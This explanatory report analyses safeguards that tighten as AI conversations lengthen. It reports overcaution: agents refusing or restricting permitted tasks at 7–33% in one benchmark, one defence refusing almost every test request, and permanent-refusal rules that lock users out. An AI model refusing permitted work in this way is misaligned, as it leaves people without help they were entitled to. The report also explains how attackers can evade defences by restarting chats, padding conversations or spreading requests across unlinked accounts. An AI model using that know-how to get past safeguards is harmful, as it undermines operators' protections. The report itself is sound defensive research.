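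| False-refusal rate | After a refusal | Chance of at least one in 50 turns | Average turns without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | Conversation continues | 39% | 0.5 |
| Constant at 1% | All later turns refused | 39% | 10.9 |
| Rising from 1% to 5.9% | Conversation continues | 83% | 1.7 |
| Rising from 1% to 5.9% | All later turns refused | 83% | 21.4 |

If the classifier's error rate stays constant, permanent refusal makes the average loss about 22 times as large, even though the classifier doesn't make more mistakes. If the error rate rises as the conversation lengthens, the average user loses more than two-fifths of the conversation.

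In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because some people's work contains far more alarming language than others'. Suppose 5% of users face a 20% chance of a false refusal at every turn and everyone else faces none. The average is still 1% per turn, but only about 5% of users get any false refusals in 50 turns, and each of them gets about ten. The overall rate would look acceptable even though the system was almost unusable for, say, toxicologists.

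Permanent refusal contributed little to THRD's protection. Ma and colleagues defend it for settings where security matters most, but acknowledge it may be too conservative for general-purpose systems and suggest making it reversible.

### What do tests of false refusal measure?

Researchers often measure false refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous. Ma and colleagues used it to compare THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defences that judge each message separately.

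| Defence | False refusals, Qwen model | False refusals, Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| THRD | 12.4% | 18.8% |
| PROACT | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 61.2% | 99.6% |

THRD added 2.8 percentage points for each model. SAGE made the Llama model refuse almost everything in the test. A defence can therefore block many attacks by refusing most requests that sound risky.

These results don't measure the effect of permanent refusal on users, because XSTest uses single messages and so has no later turns to block. They also aren't error rates for ordinary conversation, where most messages don't sound dangerous. If one message in twenty did, and THRD wrongly refused 12.4% of those, it would wrongly refuse about 0.6% of all messages. With permanent refusal, a user would still have a 27% chance of being locked out at some point in a 50-turn conversation.

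*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests longer tasks in which a simulated user works with an agent that can use tools, for an average of 14.7 turns. It counts an over-refusal when the agent refuses a permitted task or restricts it enough to impair the work. Across 13 models, the over-refusal rate ranged from 7% to 33%.

They also paired adversarial tasks with "safe twins", closely matched tasks that the rules allowed. The twins are more informative than unrelated harmless tasks because an agent can't pass them by refusing everything that looks sensitive. The table shows five of the models.

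| Model | Unsafe actions in adversarial tasks | Safe twins completed | Over-refusal of safe twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 29% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% | 32% |

The models that refused the most legitimate tasks often also took the most unsafe actions. This suggests that better judgement can reduce both kinds of error. Changing a given model's refusal threshold doesn't improve its judgement, so it would normally reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

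The rates should be read with some caution because, for Llama-3.3-70B, completed tasks and over-refusals add up to 107%. They can't be shares of the same set of tasks unless some tasks count as both. Asif and colleagues also reported how unsafe actions accumulated as they allowed more turns, but did not do the same for over-refusals. Their results show that agents refuse legitimate work during long tasks, but not whether they do so more often at turn 14 than at turn 2.

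### Can refusals increase without an attack?

Some models already refuse more when given a lot of text. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models sections of an invented encyclopaedia, up to 512,000 tokens long, and asked questions about it, some of which contained false premises. As the text approached a model's own limit, outright refusals rose from zero to between 79% and 90%.

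Nothing in the encyclopaedia was dangerous, so these weren't safety refusals. The user still doesn't get an answer. A system that becomes stricter after each refusal, or that blocks the conversation after the first one, could also treat a model's difficulty with a long document as evidence of an attack.

Hadeliya and colleagues' tests with filler text suggest that a model's own refusal rate can rise or fall as the context grows. A developer who found more refusals at turn 50 than at turn 5 would therefore have to run the same conversations without the schedule to know how many refusals the schedule had caused.

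### Less drastic responses

Instead of refusing, a system that flags a conversation as suspicious could ask a question, give a partial answer, issue a warning, refer the conversation to a person or become stricter only for a while. Any of these would still affect the 995 ordinary conversations in the invented example, but most of those users could carry on.

Answering a clarifying question takes a legitimate user one more message. Someone asking how much of a drug is fatal might explain that they are checking a patient's prescription. An attacker can lie, so the answer shouldn't remove every limit, but the system can check later turns against it. Clarifying questions work less well for an agent left to work alone. In Baumann and colleagues' data, agents worked for 55 minutes or more in about one turn in a thousand. A question near the start of such a turn could delay the work until the user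 came back, although the agent could then continue where it had stopped.

THRD's constrained answers are a kind of partial answer. THRD lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points, but few of those questions are likely to have looked risky enough to trigger the constraints, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of constrained answers. A chemist who gets three steps of a five-step safety procedure could be worse off than one who gets a refusal, unless the model makes clear that it has left something out.

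Showing users a warning would burden legitimate ones even less, but a determined attacker can ignore it. A reminder to the model may be more effective. In *HRGuard*'s test of a general safety instruction, harmful help to manipulators fell, and the share of potential victims who received protective advice rose from 86% to 93% on average. The instruction was in place from the start, so using it as a reminder in long conversations would need a separate test.

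Human review can take account of context that a classifier misses, but it is slow and expensive. Reading the 1,095 flagged conversations in the example would take about 91 hours at five minutes each. Staff would also be reading private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Human review is therefore better suited to a few of the most serious cases than to everyone who passes turn 30.

A single mistake would do less damage if the strictness relaxed over time. HRGuard's decaying risk total would fall from 6 to below 1 after twelve turns with no new risk. But the system ends the conversation at 6, so a wrongly blocked user never benefits from the decay. A version that paused or limited the conversation instead could let the user recover.

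A rule based only on length can't relax in this way, because a conversation only gets longer. The developer would have to add another condition for loosening it, such as a satisfactory explanation or a run of harmless turns. Attackers could exploit the second by padding the conversation, as some did against Corll's system.

### When are more false refusals worth it?

A strict rule is easiest to justify when the harm is so severe that one successful attack outweighs a great many interruptions. In the earlier example, stopping one more attack meant interrupting about 80 more innocent users. That would be too many interruptions to prevent an insulting poem, but few people would object to 80, or even 80,000, if they kept an attacker from getting working instructions for a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.

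That argument depends on how much the rule reduces the chance of harm. Stopping one conversation helps less if the attacker can get the same instructions elsewhere or is unlikely to be able to use them. Interruptions also affect some people more than others. For most people an interruption is an annoyance, but a vaccine researcher might lose a day's work.

The argument also supports being strict about particular subjects more than being strict in long conversations. A request for help with a biological weapon is as dangerous at turn 1 as at turn 30, so a developer who accepts this reasoning should apply the lower cut-off to such requests from the first turn. False refusals would then mainly affect people working in a few fields, and the developer could offer them verified access. Tightening limits on every subject as a conversation lengthens would also interrupt novelists and programmers,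 with no comparable benefit.

Refusal can itself cause severe harm. After hundreds of messages, someone who uses a chatbot for company may say that they are thinking about suicide. Moore and colleagues found that models were less likely to discourage self-harm after such a long history, which is a good reason to strengthen the safeguard at that point. But a model with a stricter cut-off could refuse the message because it mentions suicide, and if refusal were permanent, the conversation would end there. A safeguard for that user would need to keep the model replying while making it more likely to discourage self-harm and direct them to help.

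## Which safeguards for long conversations have companies deployed?

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed safeguards for long conversations, but only three of those they have described appear to depend on the conversation's length. Microsoft limited the number of turns in Bing Chat, Anthropic adds reminders to long conversations with its model Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT suggests that people take a break. The companies' other safeguards respond to what the user has said. None of the companies has said that it raises a refusal threshold or lowers the sampling temperature as a conversation grows.

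| Safeguard | Trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's turn limits | Length | The conversation ends |
| Claude's long-conversation reminder | Probably length | Anthropic adds instructions to the user's message |
| ChatGPT's suggested breaks | Length | The user sees a suggestion to stop for a while |
| Claude's ability to end conversations | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, or the user asking | The user can't add messages to that conversation |
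| ChatGPT's use of earlier context | Signs of self-harm or violence | ChatGPT replies more cautiously |

### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Within days, some testers published strange conversations. Fortune (2023) described one in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

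In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Only the confusion is clearly a matter of length, since copying depends on what the user writes, although Microsoft thought it took a lot of prompting.

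On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text so that it wouldn't confuse the model. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Users objected anyway. Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits slightly, saying that many users had asked for longer chats and that it had imposed the limits because of "a handful of cases". In early March, it added a turn counter and a set of stoplights below each reply to show users when they were nearing the limit. The table shows some of the later increases, as reported in Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

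| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, people could hold conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed problems. The limits may never have needed to be so low, or Microsoft may have fixed the model in the meantime. Its posts don't give the rate of odd replies before and after each change, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

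Microsoft was also changing other things about Bing during those months, so even a clear improvement could not have been credited to the turn limits alone. On the day the first limits took effect, users found that Bing would no longer discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. The March update let users choose the chatbot's tone and altered behaviour that had made some replies seem defensive.

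*The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April account of its safety measures, listed the limits as a remedy for "conversational drift", by which it meant the repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies that very long sessions could produce. Microsoft did not present the limits as a defence against jailbreaks. It dealt with harmful content and misuse separately, using classifiers and standing instructions to the model.

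Unlike a gradual schedule, Bing's turn limit made the model no stricter between turns 1 and 5. Bing then stopped answering, even if the next question was harmless. If a jailbreak had a 3% chance of succeeding on each turn, the five-turn limit would have kept the chance of a success to 14% per conversation. An attacker who used all 50 turns allowed in a day would still have had a 78% chance of at least one success.

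### Reminders in long Claude conversations

Anthropic lets the conversation continue and repeats instructions to the model. In the system prompts it published for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025, Anthropic told Claude that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and that reminders might therefore appear at the end of the user's message. Claude was to follow them if relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 (2026), dated 9 November, still describes this arrangement.

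Anthropic's long-conversation reminder probably depends on the conversation's length, but Anthropic hasn't said exactly what triggers it. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page with a prompt from April 2026, lists it among six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send when a message triggers a classifier or when "some other condition has been met". The published prompts don't give any threshold in turns or tokens, how often the reminder repeats, or its wording.

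Adding the reminder to the latest message puts it close to the request Claude is about to answer, however long the earlier text is. But users can also type text that looks like a reminder from Anthropic, so Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions and that it should be cautious about any that seem to.

An opinion article in UX Magazine quotes a user who said that every long conversation with Claude turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The article describes a pattern in which Claude works well with the user at first and becomes critical once the reminders appear. These complaints come from a critic of the feature, so they can't show how common the problem was, and the users may have blamed the reminders for changes that had other causes. But they suggest a drawback that a count of false refusals would miss, since a model can answer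 every request and still become harder to work with.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test of the reminder. The safety prompt tested in *HRGuard* helped some models far more than others, so there is little basis for guessing how much the reminder helps Claude.

### Refusals that carry over

Other instructions in Claude's prompts depend on the content of the conversation. After Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it must treat all later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. On weapons, Anthropic tells Claude to judge the conversation's output as a whole and to stop if the pieces together form a weapon design or an attack plan, even if each step seemed small. Anthropic also tells Claude not to treat its earlier help as permission to continue, which addresses the influence of earlier answers that Simhi and colleagues measured.

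In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported a similar rule about copyright in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Under this rule, once Claude has declined to reproduce a song, poem or passage from a book, it keeps declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation.

The copyright rule is much narrower than THRD's permanent refusal. A novelist who is refused the lyrics of a pop song can keep working on the novel. But all these rules are instructions to the model rather than separate checks. If Claude does stop following its instructions in long conversations, it may stop following these too.

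Anthropic also switches models based on content, passing queries on some subjects from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 5 because people could misuse Fable's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic said that the trigger was conservative and would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The switch can happen at the first turn, but long sessions could be affected more often than average because they contain more queries.

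### Claude's ability to end conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do so if the user asks, or as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them. It should not do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

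A long conversation doesn't trigger the feature by itself, although persistence takes several turns. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't add messages to it, but they can start another immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allowed editing so that people wouldn't lose important long conversations, but an attacker can also use it to go back and try a different approach.

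Anthropic introduced the feature that lets Claude end conversations largely as a precaution, in case models have a welfare that abusive conversations could harm, and not mainly to stop attackers. In simulations before release, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it had the option. The company expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, but did not report how often Claude used it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a journalist's failed attempt to make Claude end a conversation.

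The published rules have since changed. In June 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5 (2026) allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after a single warning. Willison found that the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool for ending conversations, although the model described it when asked. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses other versions in some chats, so the omission doesn't show that the company has withdrawn the tool.

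### OpenAI's warning and its response

Of the companies, OpenAI has said most directly that safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. In August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned their intentions, but many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards.

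OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation had to be before its safeguards became less reliable, so a developer couldn't use the statement to decide when to make a model stricter. The statement is consistent with Moore and colleagues' results. But a conversation with someone in distress changes in content as it grows, and OpenAI didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

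OpenAI described the break suggestions in the same announcement. ChatGPT makes them during "very long sessions", which OpenAI doesn't define, and they don't affect which requests it will answer. OpenAI also said it was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds, because some had rated messages as less serious than they were and failed to block them. It did not say that the thresholds would vary with conversation length.

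The main changes OpenAI reported in May 2026 were risk-based. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. For example, a question about a colleague's daily routine means something different after the user has written about wanting to hurt that colleague. ChatGPT can then refuse to give dangerous details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help.

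Warning signs can also appear in an earlier conversation, so OpenAI has a separate model write short factual notes called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

OpenAI reported the following improvements in what it called "safe-response performance".

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
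| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the changes, or say whether the improvements were relative or in percentage points. If the original rate was 40%, a relative improvement of 50% would raise it to 60%, while an improvement of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. Either way, the original rate was at most 67%, because the new one can't exceed 100%.

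OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, but it did not give a false-refusal rate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT more cautious with an innocent user in a later conversation.

These results provide little evidence about deliberate jailbreaks, because a careful attacker would avoid giving the signs that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice, which someone in a crisis may reveal without meaning to. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but the published tests cover only self-harm and violence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for models that work on their own for long periods. The monitor reviews the whole run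 and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing.

### Has any company isolated the effect of length?

OpenAI compared its system before and after the changes. The system did better in long conversations afterward, so the changes helped there, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the original problem came from length. No company appears to have published a test of the same request in conversations of different lengths, or a comparison of similar users with and without a length-based safeguard.

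Anthropic has published scores for both single messages and longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often three of its 2025 models responded appropriately.

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

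All three models did worse in multi-turn conversations, but the two tests measured different things. The single messages in this table all involved a clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods of self-harm. The multi-turn scenarios varied in severity, and the models could lose marks in more ways, such as refusing too much, sharing too much or pushing help too insistently. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect excessive caution, which a stricter threshold would make worse.

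Anthropic also ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, to see how the models behaved by themselves. The scores therefore don't show whether the long-conversation reminder works.

In the last test, the models had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Anthropic considers this harder because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, and Opus 4.5 91%. Both were tested on the same kind of conversation without a system prompt, so the improvement must have come from the model itself. A model that recovers this well from earlier mistakes has less need for a rule that makes it stricter at turn 30.

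## Can an attacker avoid the defence by starting a new conversation?

An attacker can avoid the defence this way if the service keeps no record of earlier conversations. A length-based rule is most lenient at turn 1, and anyone can return to turn 1 by opening a new chat. To prevent this, the service needs to keep a record across conversations, which has drawbacks for ordinary users and may not stop an attacker with several accounts. Nobody appears to have tested restarts against a length-based rule, so the evidence in this section comes from invented examples, models of computer security and tests of related defences.

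### What a restart gains

Suppose a schedule works very well. The hazard (the chance that the safeguard fails at a given turn) is 3% for the first five turns and 0.5% after that. An attacker has 30 turns to spend and can use them in two ways:

- One 30-turn conversation succeeds with probability 1 − 0.97⁵ × 0.995²⁵, or 24%.
- Six new five-turn conversations succeed with probability 1 − 0.97³⁰, or 60%.

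The second figure is what the attacker would get with no schedule at all, because none of the six conversations reaches the strict turns.

The calculation assumes that each turn is an independent chance, that every new conversation starts at 3%, that the attacker can open new conversations freely and that the service doesn't link the six conversations. Independence is doubtful because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. If half of all harmful requests could never succeed and the other half had double the hazard at every turn, restarting would still double the average success rate, from 21% to 42%.

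Restarting also discards the earlier conversation, which matters if the attack depends on it. The table shows what happens if each conversation has to begin with preparatory turns that cannot succeed.

| Preparatory turns | One 30-turn conversation | Six five-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 60% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 12% | 0% |

Restarting is better for the attacker than continuing, unless repeating the preparation would take up the whole lenient period. A length-based rule can therefore hinder attacks that need a long build-up, but it does little against those that can succeed early. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that, on average, about half of a successful attack's messages were enough to recover its progress, so an attacker who restarts may not need to repeat the whole conversation.

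A developer could shorten the lenient period, but removing it entirely would just make the model strict from the first turn. A daily limit on turns, like the one Microsoft set for Bing Chat, counts turns across all of a user's conversations, so starting a new one doesn't reset the count.

### Why delay needs detection

Slowing an attacker down can be worthwhile even if every safeguard eventually fails. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) describes two ways to protect a computer network with several imperfect defences. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one defence stops the attacker. In a delay strategy, the defender expects them all to fail, but hopes to find and remove the attacker first.

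Suppose the defender detects attackers at a constant rate λ, and each defence takes time τ to overcome. The chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is exp(−λτ). For *n* defences in a row, these chances multiply:

*P*(getting through) = exp(−λτ*n*)

If the defender takes ten hours on average to notice an attacker, λ is 0.1 per hour. With five defences that take two hours each, λτ*n* is 1, and the attacker gets through 37% of the time. Doubling the delay to four hours reduces this to 14%. Doubling the detection rate or the number of defences would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies all three. The formula assumes that attackers cover their tracks, so the defences they have already broken give the defender no further clues.

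A safeguard that slows attackers but records nothing has a detection rate of zero. The formula then gives the attacker a success probability of exp(0), which is 1, however long the delay and however many defences there are. This applies to a length-based rule that refuses more requests at turn 30 but keeps no record of them when the user opens a new chat.

Even modest detection would lower the attacker's chance of success in the earlier example. If the service has a 20% chance of banning the user after each failed five-turn conversation, the attacker's chance of success over six conversations falls from 60% to 40%. With unlimited conversations it reaches only 45%, whereas without detection it would approach 100%. These figures assume that a banned user can't return, and the ban achieves almost nothing if a new account is free.

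*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) extends the model to many attempts. With *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ*n*))ᴺ.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they get past it. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through all 15 undetected is below 5%. If the defender detected 10% of attempts, the chance would be about one in a hundred million. If the defender detected none, every attacker would certainly succeed, after roughly 300 attempts each. These results depend on the defences failing independently and on the defender repairing them after each detection. A chatbot's safeguards may share weaknesses, so adding another could help much less.

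Delaying attackers can deter those with limited time, even if they aren't detected. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by the hours they add to an attack. A hypothetical developer pays testers to get harmful help from a model. When the system would have banned a tester, it instead tells them so and adds time to their score. A second team estimates how much time to add by finding out how hard it is to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

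The developer then estimates how many attackers would still be willing to spend that long. If safeguards add 50 hours to a project that would otherwise take 100, an attacker must be willing to spend 150 hours to have the same chance of success as before. Clymer and colleagues apply this to novices attempting something that takes weeks, and they warn that the numbers would be very uncertain. Delay would deter an automated attack much less, because the attacker doesn't have to be present while it runs.

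### Keeping a record of each user

A service could detect repeated attempts by keeping a risk record for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this against attackers who split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. These attacks pose the same problem as restarts because the evidence is spread over separate conversations. They are not always jailbreaks in the strict sense, though, since the model may have no reason to refuse any single question.

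One defence scores every message and keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones, whichever conversations they came from. A language model then classifies the user as harmful or harmless based on these messages together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC (the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one) rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier trained on the same kind of attack, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

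Keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless messages can't push the suspicious ones out of the record. Brown and colleagues found that a large share of harmless messages still caused considerably more false alarms. They also simulated their users by drawing messages at random from test sets. A real person who uses a chatbot every day for years may build up 30 suspicious-looking messages by chance, so a lifetime record could have the same false-alarm problem as a very long conversation.

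The defence also needs a stable way to identify each user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who can use accounts that the service can't connect. It proves that the same sequence of requests could come from one attacker who combines the answers or from several unrelated users who don't. A defence based only on the requests and accounts has to treat the two cases alike.

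Some protection is still possible if the attacker gets only one attempt. If ordinary users return to familiar accounts and attackers arrive on new ones, the service can be stricter with new accounts, which is nearly the reverse of a length-based rule. This approach fails if many ordinary users are also new, or if attackers can retry freely, because they learn from each decision what the service will allow.

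Sun and colleagues then tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each defence to wrongly block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. These results apply when attackers can create new identities for free and the service cannot link them. They conclude that a service needs another source of evidence or control, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account.

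A service could instead look for similar requests across all its users. Researchers first used this kind of defence to protect image classifiers, where only attackers sent many similar images. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot users often send similar requests too. For example, a class of students might all ask about the same assignment. The service therefore has to judge whether each group of requests is harmful, and it has to monitor everyone's messages to find the groups.

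### When a mistake follows the user

A false alarm does more damage when it applies to an account. If a service wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, someone who has 500 conversations a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag in that time. If the flag ends with the conversation, that person can open a new chat and carry on, as an attacker can. If it stays with the account, one mistake could make the model stricter in every later conversation or end the user's access.

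Recent account closures at OpenAI show how such a mistake can harm users, although the company had not explained the closures and they may have had nothing to do with jailbreaks. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified complaints from users who could no longer reach their saved chats, which for a novelist could include months of notes.

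Making new accounts harder to get also has drawbacks. 机器之心 reports that in early November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Such a limit makes replacing a banned account more expensive, but it can also affect a family that shares a computer. Checking identity documents would link accounts more reliably, but it would shut out people who lack the documents or don't want a company to connect their name to their health questions.

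The service also has to decide how much to store. Storing only a risk score reveals less about a person than storing their messages, but then neither the user nor a reviewer can check what caused the score. OpenAI's short-lived safety summaries are one compromise. An expiry date lets ordinary users recover from a mistake, but a patient attacker can wait until the record expires.

### Learning from refused attempts

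A defence can also carry information forward without keeping a file on each user. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested a system that learns while people are using it. A small language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model. The small model is trained to remove the wording that disguises a harmful request, so that the main model recognises the request and refuses it.

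The system keeps training this rewriter during use. When the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. In the experiment, the system updated the rewriter every five prompts. It also retrained on earlier examples and damped repeated changes in the same direction, so that a burst of similar attacks wouldn't distort the rewriter.

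The table gives average attack success rates across four automated attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on each of the other models, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Main model | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The updates prevented roughly a third of the attacks that still worked against the fixed rewriter. They slightly worsened a statistical measure of answer quality on harmless questions, but the score was still better than with no defence.

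This approach addresses the restart problem more directly than a turn counter does, because opening a new chat wouldn't undo what the rewriter had learned. It also doesn't need to link an attacker's accounts, because everyone shares the same rewriter. But sharing also means that a mistake in one conversation could affect other people. The system identifies a refusal by looking for any of 208 phrases, so if the model wrongly refused a harmless prompt, the system would count that prompt as harmful and could make the model more likely to refuse similar requests. The system also wouldn't learn from an attack that never triggers a refusal.

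The test also used about one harmful prompt for every two harmless ones, a far higher share of attacks than most services are likely to see. Kaneko and colleagues warn that the method may not work against new kinds of jailbreak and that the updates require extra computation.

### What *The Defense Trilemma* proves

If restarts, delays and records all leave gaps, one might ask whether a perfect defence is possible at all. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one kind is not. They consider a wrapper, which is software that changes a prompt before the model receives it, and show that it can't have all three of these properties:

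- Continuity: a small change to the prompt produces only a small change in the wrapper's output.
- Preserved usefulness: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt leads to a result whose risk score is below the cut-off.

For example, suppose every prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, its position is its risk score, and the cut-off is 0.5. The wrapper must leave the prompts at 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave that prompt unchanged too. That prompt's score is not below the cut-off, so the wrapper isn't complete.

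The general proof replaces the line with any connected space of prompts, meaning one that isn't in separate pieces. Real prompts are made of distinct tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues treat them as samples from a continuous space. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This may not be a serious drawback, because a wrapper could safely replace every harmful prompt with the same harmless one.

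For conversations, Bhatt and colleagues apply the argument at each turn. The risk score and the wrapper can both depend on everything said so far. As long as some prompts are safe and others unsafe at a given turn, at least one prompt exactly at the cut-off passes through unchanged. Making the wrapper stricter as the conversation lengthens would change which prompts are at the cut-off, but at least one would still pass through.

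The theorem counts a result as unsafe only if its score is above the cut-off, so a point at the cut-off is not yet a harmful output. If the developer sets the cut-off low enough, the model's reply at that point might be a polite refusal. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem would then be true but harmless. They also prove that some prompts stay above the cut-off if risk rises steeply enough near the boundary, but the multi-turn theorem doesn't include this stronger result. It also doesn't give the probability that an attacker finds the boundary point, so it gives no hazard for any turn.

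The theorem also doesn't cover most of the safeguards that a length-based rule would control. A classifier that answers a request scored at 0.79 and refuses one scored at 0.81 is not continuous, since a tiny change in the prompt can turn an answer into a refusal. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such classifiers, along with safety training, filters on the model's output and systems whose thresholds adapt.

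## What should be tested before such a safeguard is switched on?

Developers need experiments to find out how well a threshold that tightens with conversation length would work, because no theorem establishes this. The most informative experiment would compare it with a constant threshold that wrongly refuses ordinary users equally often. Outperforming the unchanged system wouldn't show that strictness should depend on length, because any stricter rule will stop some extra attacks. No one appears to have published the comparison with a constant threshold, but related studies suggest how to set it up and what could make its results unreliable.

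### Five versions of the same system

The experiment needs four kinds of conversation.

| | Short (about 3 turns) | Long (about 40 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug | A novelist works on a hospital thriller, then asks the same question |
| Adversarial | An attacker asks for help with a poisoning almost at once | An attacker builds up to the same request, or makes it after a long run of harmless turns |

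The developer runs all four kinds through five versions of the system:

1. no change, with a fixed threshold and temperature;
2. a threshold schedule, which lowers the risk score needed for a refusal as the conversation lengthens;
3. a sampling temperature that falls with length;
4. both schedules together;
5. a constant stricter threshold that produces the same total number of false refusals as version 2.

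Simulated users have to react to the system's replies, because a refusal at turn 12 changes what a person writes at turn 13. Replaying recorded conversations would not capture this effect.

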